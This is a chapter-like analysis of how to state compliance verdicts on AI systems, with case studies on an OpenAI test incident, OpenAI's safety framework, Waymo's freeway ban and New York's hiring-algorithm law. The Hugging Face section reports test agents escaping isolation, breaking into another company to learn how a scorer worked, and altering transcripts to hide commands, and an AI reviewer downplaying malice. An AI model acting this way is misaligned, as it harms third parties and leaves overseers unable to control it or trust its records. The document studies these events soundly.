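### Promises kept, broken and undetermined

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026), an audit of AI decision models, shows how often simple acceptance goes wrong. The models choose among options written in plain language, such as which department should handle a message, and give a probability for each. Software built on such a model can act alone when the probability is above a threshold and pass other cases to a person. Its operator might promise that 95% of the decisions the software makes alone will be right.

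To keep that promise, the operator has to pick the threshold from a sample of cases with known answers. Brom and Weigang compared three ways of doing this:

- The *point rule* takes the lowest threshold at which accuracy in the sample meets the target. This is simple acceptance.
- The *Beta rule* takes the lowest threshold at which a lower bound on accuracy meets the target.
- *Learn then Test* starts from high thresholds and moves down only while a statistical test supports the promise.

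They treated a set of test cases as the whole population, drew thousands of samples from it, and counted how often each rule chose a threshold that fell short. The promise was that a rule would fall short in at most 5% of samples. They called it *kept* if the 95% interval for the share of samples that fell short was entirely at or below 5%, *broken* if the interval was entirely above 5%, and *undetermined* if it included values on both sides of 5%. When a case was undetermined after 2,000 samples, they reran it with 10,000.

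The point rule broke the promise in 147 of 190 evaluations. The Beta rule kept it in 183, broke it in one and left six undetermined, while Learn then Test kept it in all 190. The safer rules involved a trade-off like that of a guard band, because they left the software fewer cases to decide alone. With a commercial model called Jev, the software decided an average of 659 cases in 1,000 alone under the point rule, 494 under the Beta rule and 478 under Learn then Test.

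Brom and Weigang count the software's promise as kept even if it decides no cases alone, because it then makes no mistakes. A "kept" verdict can therefore mean less than it seems to. On a set of political claims to be rated for truthfulness, none of the rules let the software decide any cases. A verdict on the insurer's agent would have the same flaw if the agent complied by refusing to discuss anyone's account.

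The verdicts also apply only to cases like those in the sample. When Brom and Weigang set Jev's threshold on English text, a 95% guarantee held in only 8 of 51 other language versions. Even on new cases from the same collection, a 99% guarantee under Learn then Test failed for one model in 30% of samples.

### What financial auditors' opinions offer

Financial auditors have more verdicts to choose from. Under the international standard ISA 705, an auditor who cannot give a company's accounts a clean opinion must give one of three others. Which one depends on whether the auditor found errors or could not get enough evidence, and on whether the problem is *pervasive*, meaning roughly that it affects much of the accounts or is fundamental to understanding them.

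| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | Closest verdict on the insurer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | The evidence is sufficient and shows no material error | Compliant |
| Qualified | There is a material error or gap in the evidence, but it is not pervasive | Compliant, except for a named part |
| Adverse | There are material errors, and they are pervasive | Non-compliant |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence, and the gap could be pervasive | Undetermined |

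AI auditors should copy the distinction between "we found a problem" and "we could not find out", which a plain pass or fail doesn't show. The qualified opinion is useful too. Suppose the insurer's phone log is missing for three days in March, so nobody can tell whether callers on those days passed a check by phone. The auditor can still give a verdict on the other 28 days instead of declaring the whole month undetermined.

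But that verdict needs enough evidence of its own. If conversations are spread evenly over the month, about 290 of the 3,000 fall on the missing days. The remaining 2,710, if all clean, give an upper bound of 0.11%, so the auditor would need another 285 clean conversations from the other 28 days to report compliance. An exception can also hide the cases that matter most, as "compliant, except for callers in a hurry" would if hurried callers are the ones whose data leak. Under a "never" rule, an exception cannot excuse a confirmed breach in the period it covers.

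Financial auditors also distinguish two levels of assurance. *Reasonable assurance* is high but not absolute, and the auditor expresses it as a positive opinion that the accounts are fair. *Limited assurance* rests on less work, often mainly questioning staff and comparing figures, and the auditor says only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts are wrong.

The distinction carries over to AI, but the negative wording is risky because a reader might not notice how much weaker it is than a finding of compliance. An auditor who reads 300 clean conversations can truthfully say that nothing suggested a breach, yet the breach rate could still be 1%, ten times the tolerance. Neither level of assurance corresponds to a fixed confidence level, so an AI auditor who uses these terms should also give the upper bound on the breach rate.

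Materiality carries over less well. A financial auditor judges whether an error is large enough to influence people who rely on the accounts, but the insurer's rule already states its tolerance as a number. An auditor who called two breaches "immaterial" would be replacing that tolerance with their own.

### Who bears an undetermined result

An undetermined verdict leaves open what should happen next. The insurer's agent will either answer calls tomorrow or not, so the decision has to go against someone even when the evidence is inconclusive.

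Under ISO 14253-1, uncertainty counts against whoever is trying to prove something, unless the parties agree otherwise. A supplier has to show that its parts meet the specification, and a customer who wants to return them has to show that they do not, so a reading in the uncertainty zone is not enough for either.

The same division makes sense for AI systems. An undetermined result should count against the provider when it needs approval to sell or use a system, and against the authority when it wants to fine the provider for a breach. If the auditor finds three breaches in 3,000 conversations, the insurer should not get an approval that requires proof of compliance, and it should not pay a fine that requires proof of non-compliance. These outcomes are consistent because neither side has proved its claim.

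The Bureau of Indian Standards edition gives the example of a reseller who can neither prove to the customer that a product conforms nor prove to the supplier that it doesn't. Similarly, if the insurer bought its agent from a vendor, three breaches would leave it unable to satisfy a regulator or claim its money back. The standard suggests that a reseller might pass on the supplier's test results. That would help the insurer less, because the vendor's test conversations may not resemble those with the insurer's callers.

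The burden of proof also affects how much evidence people collect. A provider that has to prove compliance gains from a larger sample if its agent is good. If the authority has to prove a breach, the provider gains nothing from better measurement and may prefer a vague record. With 3,000 conversations, an agent at twice the tolerance would avoid a verdict of non-compliance about 61% of the time. With 30,000, it would avoid one less than 1% of the time. An authority that bears the burden therefore needs the power to demand large samples.

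There is a good case for an exception when the provider caused the gap. If the insurer chose not to keep records of identity checks, it should not escape a fine just because nobody can tell whether the checks took place. The authority could presume that a check did not happen unless the insurer shows otherwise. But a storage failure can destroy records without anyone being at fault, so the presumption should be strongest where the law required the records or the insurer deleted them after learning of the investigation.

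### When a danger cannot be ruled out

Sometimes a developer or regulator treats a system as dangerous because nobody has shown that it is not. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards on this basis in May 2025. It explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not established that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but could no longer clearly rule this out.

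The case for such a *precautionary verdict* is that wrongly accepting a system can do far more harm than wrongly holding it back. If it is 1,000 times worse, the evidence threshold derived earlier allows acceptance only when the odds of danger are at most 1 to 1,000. A regulator who thinks a system is 99% likely to be safe should still hold it back or restrict it. Waiting for proof of danger makes little sense if the proof would be a catastrophe. A developer can also be more honest with this verdict than with the alternatives, because it allows precautions without pretending to know that the model is dangerous.

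One objection is that "cannot be ruled out" is true of almost anything. Three thousand clean conversations cannot rule out a breach rate of 1 in 10,000, and even three million cannot rule out 1 in 10 million. The phrase therefore means little until someone specifies the rate or level of capability that the evidence would have to exclude.

The verdict can also encourage weak testing. An evaluator who does less work can rule out less, so the verdict may reflect the evaluator's effort more than the system's danger. A developer that has already accepted the safeguards has little reason to pay for tests that would settle the question. It might also keep writing "cannot rule out" after the evidence is strong enough to show that the model is dangerous, a more embarrassing finding that may call for stronger measures.

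Precautions can also do harm. If the insurer turned its agent off whenever the verdict was undetermined, customers might wait for hours during a flood. The insurer should therefore compare the agent with whatever would replace it, rather than with perfection, because a tired member of staff can also disclose data to the wrong caller.

On balance, precaution is justified as a decision about what to do, provided nobody presents it as a finding about the system. The verdict should remain undetermined, with the precaution stated separately. In a similar OIML example from food inspection, a laboratory tests animal samples for nandrolone, a banned growth promoter that also occurs naturally in some animals. A reading of at least 2.37 micrograms per litre, against a limit of 2.00, makes a sample "suspect" and leads to a confirmation test. The "suspect" label requires much stronger evidence than "cannot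 be ruled out", but inspectors know in advance what it means and which test comes next. Anyone who issues a precautionary verdict on an AI system should also explain what it means and which test comes next.

### What to state with the verdict

A verdict stated without its conditions is easy to misuse, because readers will apply it to whatever system they are considering. The auditor should state at least the following.

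| What to state | For the insurer |
|---|---|
| System version | The model, instructions and tools in service on 1 March |
| Period | 1 to 31 March |
| Conditions | Real callers, drawn at random, with no special test of fraudsters or emergencies |
| Detector error | Who read the conversations, and what share of breaches they may have missed |
| Confidence | 95%, fixed before the draw |
| Assumptions | The phone log is complete, and the stored conversations include all that took place |
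| Expiry | The date or change after which nobody should rely on the verdict for current use |
| What would reverse it | The findings that would make the auditor withdraw it |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s December 2026 report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, is a good example of stating the conditions behind a result. The two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulation of a company network without human help in every completed run. AISI disclosed that the models' safeguards were off, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

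All three conditions made the attack easier, so the result shows what the models can do against an undefended network with that starting access. This is relevant to rating their capabilities, and AISI says it supports OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both. The result does not show that a customer could do the same through the public product, or that the attack would succeed against a company with alert security staff. AISI had explained earlier that its simulated networks lack defensive tools and do not penalise a model for setting off alerts.

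The setup error is the most instructive of these conditions because omitting it would have made the result look more impressive. Since AISI disclosed it, readers can discount the result or ask for a rerun without the extra access. Readers who want a success rate also need to know how many runs did not finish.

Detector error could change the insurer's verdict, because with 3,000 clean conversations the upper bound is only just below the 0.1% tolerance. If the readers would catch fewer than about 99.8% of real breaches, the bound rises above the tolerance and the verdict becomes undetermined. The auditor can allow for this by planning a slightly larger sample. With 3,152 clean conversations, the verdict would hold even if the readers missed one breach in 20.

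Sokolov and colleagues propose issuing each compliance score with a certificate like those for calibrated instruments. The certificate would identify the model, its version and the test data, and give the score, its interval and the method and settings needed to reproduce them. A digital signature would make later changes detectable, but it would not show that the certificate was accurate. Their worked example sets a "recalibrate-by" date 90 days after issue. They do not derive this period from how fast the system changes, so the insurer should not adopt it by default.

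A compliance verdict on an AI system needs an expiry date more than a verdict on most machines does. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is about *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. In traditional engineering, such an argument stays largely valid until the next design change or certification. But an AI application may depend on another company's model, which can change outside the application owner's control, and people may discover new capabilities after release.

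A correct finding that the agent complied in March will always be true, but it does not justify assuming indefinitely that the agent still behaves the same way. The insurer therefore needs a calendar date on which reliance ends, to cover changes that nobody notices, and a list of events that end it sooner, such as a new model. Monitoring for drift can add to that list, as could a continuous compliance signal of the kind Dussert proposes.

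The auditor should also say what would reverse the finding about March. If the agent held 100,000 conversations that month, the rule allowed 100 breaches, so 101 confirmed breaches would refute the verdict even if the sample contained none. One customer's complaint about a leak would not, although the auditor should check whether the readers would have recognised the leak.

### A poor wording and a good one

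After 3,000 clean conversations, the insurer might want to publish this:

> Independent testing has confirmed that our AI agent is fully compliant and never shares your data with anyone unauthorised.

The word "never" claims more than any sample could show, and a single leak next week would make the sentence false. "Fully compliant" does not name a rule. Readers also cannot tell which version the auditor examined, or when, and so cannot know whether the statement still applies to the agent they are talking to. The auditor could instead write:

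> From 1 to 31 March, the version of the agent in service on 1 March complied with the rule that at most 1 in 1,000 conversations may disclose account data to a caller who has not passed an identity check. The auditor drew 3,000 of the month's 100,000 conversations at random, and two people read each one and found no breach. With 95% confidence, the breach rate was at most 0.0998%. This assumes that the phone log is complete and that the readers would catch at least 99.9% of breaches. If they would catch fewer than about 99.8%, the verdict is undetermined. The result applies to the callers of March and does not show how the agent responds to skilled fraudsters or to a sudden rise in urgent calls. Nobody should rely on this verdict for current use after 30 June, or after any earlier change to the model, its instructions or its tools. The auditor will withdraw it if more than 100 breaches from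 March come to light, and will review it if the phone log proves incomplete.

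## Four recent compliance judgements examined

Published judgements on AI systems are seldom as explicit about their conditions as the auditor's wording is. Readers usually have to work out which rule the assessor applied, what record they had, and whether they established a breach or only alleged one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It meant to isolate the agents taking the test from one another and from the internet, but many got out, and hundreds broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI does not dispute this much. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the company acknowledged in August that its models had bypassed its isolation controls. Hugging Face said that the intruders had accessed five customer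 datasets but had not affected any other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a detailed outside account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. The three spent six days at OpenAI and answered seven factual questions, such as which models took part and whether the agents hid their actions. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

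Their record was unusually rich, with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. To check how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. They estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The missing activity could hardly overturn a finding that hundreds of agents took part.

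Tampering is a more serious concern. In at least 96 of the transcripts, agents had made the record show a different command from the one that ran. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they may have missed subtler ones.

The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the model often took the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case its summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. The investigators found errors when they spot-checked its work, and they expect that others remain.

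### Why the agents did it

The agents' motive is an inner property, so the investigators had to infer it. Hugging Face concluded the intruders were trying to get the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Part of the evidence comes from the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An AI agent read their transcripts and tagged the reasons each one expressed. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in other agents' records. When it had to pick a primary motive for each agent, it picked the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30.

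These tags are weak evidence on their own. The investigators did not have time to check them carefully and think the two motives are often hard to tell apart. If the tagger had mislabelled 15 of the 60, the two motives would be tied.

The agents' earlier actions are better evidence. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the answer improperly. Many also had no honest way to pass, because 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the permitted way, according to the test's designers. An agent in that position has little reason to steal an answer but a strong reason to find out how the scorer works. The investigators' reading is therefore more plausible for most of the agents, though many probably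 had both aims.

The investigators disclose several limits on their work. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information. The investigators could not run the internal model that most of the agents used. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models worth roughly $400,000. They also say that they wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders after incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting the report, though they stand by their conclusions.

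### The same events under different laws

Wijk and colleagues did not say whether OpenAI had broken any rule. Several authorities are now asking whether it did, and what they must determine differs from law to law.

| Law | Question | Evidence that would help to decide it | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance | Did OpenAI mislead or endanger the public? | Its public statements, its safeguards, and what its staff knew before the attack | Lawsuit filed |
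| SB 53's rules on reporting incidents | Was the harm or danger serious enough to report? | Injuries, damage and the scale of the risk | The state reportedly said no |
| The EU's AI Act | Did OpenAI assess and reduce the risks, and does the Act cover models under test? | Risk assessments, the design of the test environment, and the scope of the Act's research exemption | Requests for information |

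California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it had assured the public such tests were strictly controlled. The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief" and has yet to prove them.

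OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. As Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), he added that the company had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Neither point addresses the allegation about what OpenAI knew before July, and the attack may even have been easier to foresee if every major lab has the problem.

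The METR and Redwood findings support only part of the state's case. The investigators confirmed that hundreds of agents coordinated an attack, but they had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Several OpenAI researchers told them that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. That was a warning sign, but the researchers' account does not show who had noticed it before the attack. Dated alerts and internal messages could show this. The agents' motive matters much less here, because a break-in can be foreseeable whether the agents want answers or information about a scorer.

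Bonta says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint contrasts this with the 27 incidents the company had disclosed publicly. The gap would be good evidence of deception if OpenAI had implied that its public list was complete. Otherwise, it shows only that the public knew about a minority of the incidents.

The choice of unit matters here too, because the state seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total would be $400,000 if a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, and $5 billion if it counted one for each of a million misled users.

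Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If Bonta is right, OpenAI is partly responsible for the gaps in the state's evidence, which is a reason to hold those gaps against the company.

SB 53 played no part in the state's response at first. Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that, according to the state, the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The law's definition of catastrophic risk, as a California State Assembly committee analysis gives it, includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, but only where a single incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause damage above $1 billion. Fortune (2026) explained in August that a loss of control generally has to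 cause injury or damage before a company must report it. A decision that the incident was not reportable is therefore compatible with everything Bonta alleges, and does not mean that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

The European inquiry is at an earlier stage. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained access to three outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that both companies had volunteered documents, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. She did not name the companies.

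Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to testing, because it exempts research. If they are right, even perfect evidence about the attack could not show a breach of the Act's duties. The obvious objection is that the agents did not stay inside the test. The AI Office has to decide whether the exemption applies before it can reach a verdict on the facts.

Other authorities have described failings as established before making any findings. Fifteen states demanded information from OpenAI on 3 August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena and announced an investigation into OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". A subpoena helps investigators find out whether safeguards were adequate, but this wording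 presupposed that they were not.

### A risk assessment that did not appear

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The law requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, and the dispute is over what OpenAI's framework commits it to.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes tiers, from 1 to 3, of how dangerous a model's capabilities are. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any of them a tier. Their system cards, which describe a model's testing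 and safeguards at launch, had no sections corresponding to the four categories.

OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. But according to the Midas Project, that framework does not include an assessment of loss of control.

This judgement requires no sample or error correction, because anyone can open a system card and see what is in it. The only gap in the evidence is that OpenAI's framework also allows it to publish assessments in "other reporting", so a search of the system cards alone cannot prove that no assessment has appeared. OpenAI could resolve this by pointing to the document that contains the assessment.

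The harder question is what the framework promises. Four passages matter most:

- OpenAI estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable".
- It currently estimates the severity and probability of harm for three of the four categories, including loss of control.
- It calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and lists no tiers for it. It also calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except for risks from AI self-improvement.
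- When a model launches, it publishes "details of these assessments".

None of these passages commits OpenAI to publishing a tier. The accusation is overstated if it means that OpenAI had to announce a tier in all four categories, especially since the framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation.

A narrower accusation is stronger. OpenAI says in the framework that it assesses loss of control and publishes details of its assessments at launch. A launch without any details about loss of control is hard to reconcile with those statements.

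OpenAI could argue that the sentence about publication describes its usual practice and is not a promise. This defence is weak because SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework, and that duty would mean little if it excluded the practices the framework describes. OpenAI could more plausibly argue that "details" need not cover every category, or that its published cyber evaluations are enough.

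OpenAI may have carried out an assessment without publishing it. If the framework required only that the assessment be done, the deciding evidence would be inside the company, and an outsider's verdict should be undetermined. The evidence points towards a breach of the duty to publish, unless the details appeared elsewhere or a court reads the sentence more loosely. For now, the breach is a watchdog's allegation. The heading of California's November complaint cites the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

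A similar dispute arose in February over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the Midas Project had misread the Preparedness Framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, and it believed the model lacked that autonomy. In both disputes, OpenAI relied on its own reading of a rule it had written.

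One remedy would be to interpret unclear wording against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts. Companies might then promise less, since it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are", as Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston told Forlini. That risk still seems worth taking, because the public can at least see how little a company has promised when the promise is short and clear.

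### Waymo's freeway ban and its safety record

Three driverless Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 in California on 5 November 2026, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, on Highway 280, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways.

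Paoletto reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) that the department had concluded Waymo's cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". It said the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite corrective actions and earlier restrictions. The ban will last until Waymo corrects the issues, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

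Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collision. It said it was working with the state to resume freeway driving, and it paused freeway rides in its other markets to evaluate its performance. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second such pause of the year.

The company also had a much larger body of evidence in its favour. In November, Fortune reported on a Waymo analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that the cars had been involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Chance cannot explain a difference this large. Even if human drivers would have had only 100 injury crashes over that distance, an equally safe fleet would practically never have as few as 18. The fairness of the comparison is more doubtful, because Waymo made it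 itself and the result depends on how it matched roads and conditions and estimated the number of unreported human crashes.

The ban and the 82% figure can both be justified because the figure is based on a count of injury crashes. A car that enters a closure without hitting anyone adds nothing to that count, so the figure would not reflect the danger to road workers until one was hurt. The analysis also ended in June, more than four months before the Route 101 incident, and Waymo may have changed its software or routes since then.

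An overall average can also hide a serious problem in rare conditions. Suppose freeway closures accounted for 0.1% of the miles and 0.1% of the injury crashes human drivers would have had. If Waymo's cars had ten times as many injury crashes as human drivers there and 83% fewer everywhere else, the overall reduction would still be 82%.

The department's evidence strongly supports the finding that Waymo's cars do not reliably recognise closures, since the problem returned after attempts to fix it. It does not show how often they fail, which would require a count of the closures they handled correctly. The three cars on Route 101 are weaker evidence than three separate incidents, because similar cars met the same closure. The evidence also does not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways, but a regulator that must prevent imminent hazards does not need to prove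 that before it acts.

Because of the ban, some passengers will travel with human drivers instead. If Waymo's safety advantage extends to freeways, a long ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. The department has limited this risk by restricting only freeway driving and by making the ban temporary.

Deaths are much harder to judge than injuries because they are much rarer. The standard requirement of 275 million miles without a death comes from a 2016 calculation by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. They applied the rule of three to the death rate for human drivers in the United States, about 1.09 per 100 million miles.

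Each death in the record would raise the requirement, as the table shows for 95% confidence.

| Deaths in the record | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than 1.09 | Upper bound after 270 million miles, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 1.11 |
| 1 | 435 million | 1.76 |
| 2 | 578 million | 2.33 |

Waymo's mileage is therefore close to the minimum needed to show that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers, and that minimum assumes a record with no deaths. Showing that they cause 82% fewer deaths would take about 1.5 billion miles without a death, far more than Waymo has driven.

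Waymo could argue that deaths probably fall in proportion to injuries. That is a reasonable working assumption, but it needs its own evidence, particularly on freeways, where cars travel faster. The 1.09 figure is also an average over all kinds of American roads, which differ from the places where Waymo operates. And the calculation uses one constant death rate for the fleet, although its software has changed over the years.

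### New York's audit of its hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless the software has had a bias audit within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

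An independent auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, or how highly it scores them, and compares the groups using *impact ratios*. If a tool selected 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the ratio for women would be 0.75. The duty is to follow a process, so an employer can comply even if the published ratios are low.

The city department that enforces the law reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. Staff of the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential instances, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's December 2025 report on the city's enforcement called it "ineffective".

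The auditors blamed the department's procedures. Its staff had not used their formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. Anyone can see whether a company has posted an audit, but judging whether the auditor used suitable data takes some expertise. One would expect the gap between the two counts if the department mostly checked that an audit existed.

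The 17 issues are potential violations, and one of the 32 companies may have had several. Some might turn out not to be violations once the employer explained its data or its relationship with the auditor. Even on cautious assumptions, though, the department's review looks poor. If only four of the 17 were real, and the department's one finding was among them, it still missed the other three.

Neither count shows how common violations are across the city. The 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits. An employer that used such a tool and published nothing would be in clear breach but not on the list.

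The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. This reply is weak because the complaints system barely worked. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. Few complaints would get through whether violations were common or rare, so the lack of complaints is hardly any evidence either way.

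The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It will consult the technology office and improve its reviews of bias audits. But it declined to study why there are so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found. It may review some of them. Any it does not review will stay undetermined, although the city has the power to question the employers and decide whether they complied.
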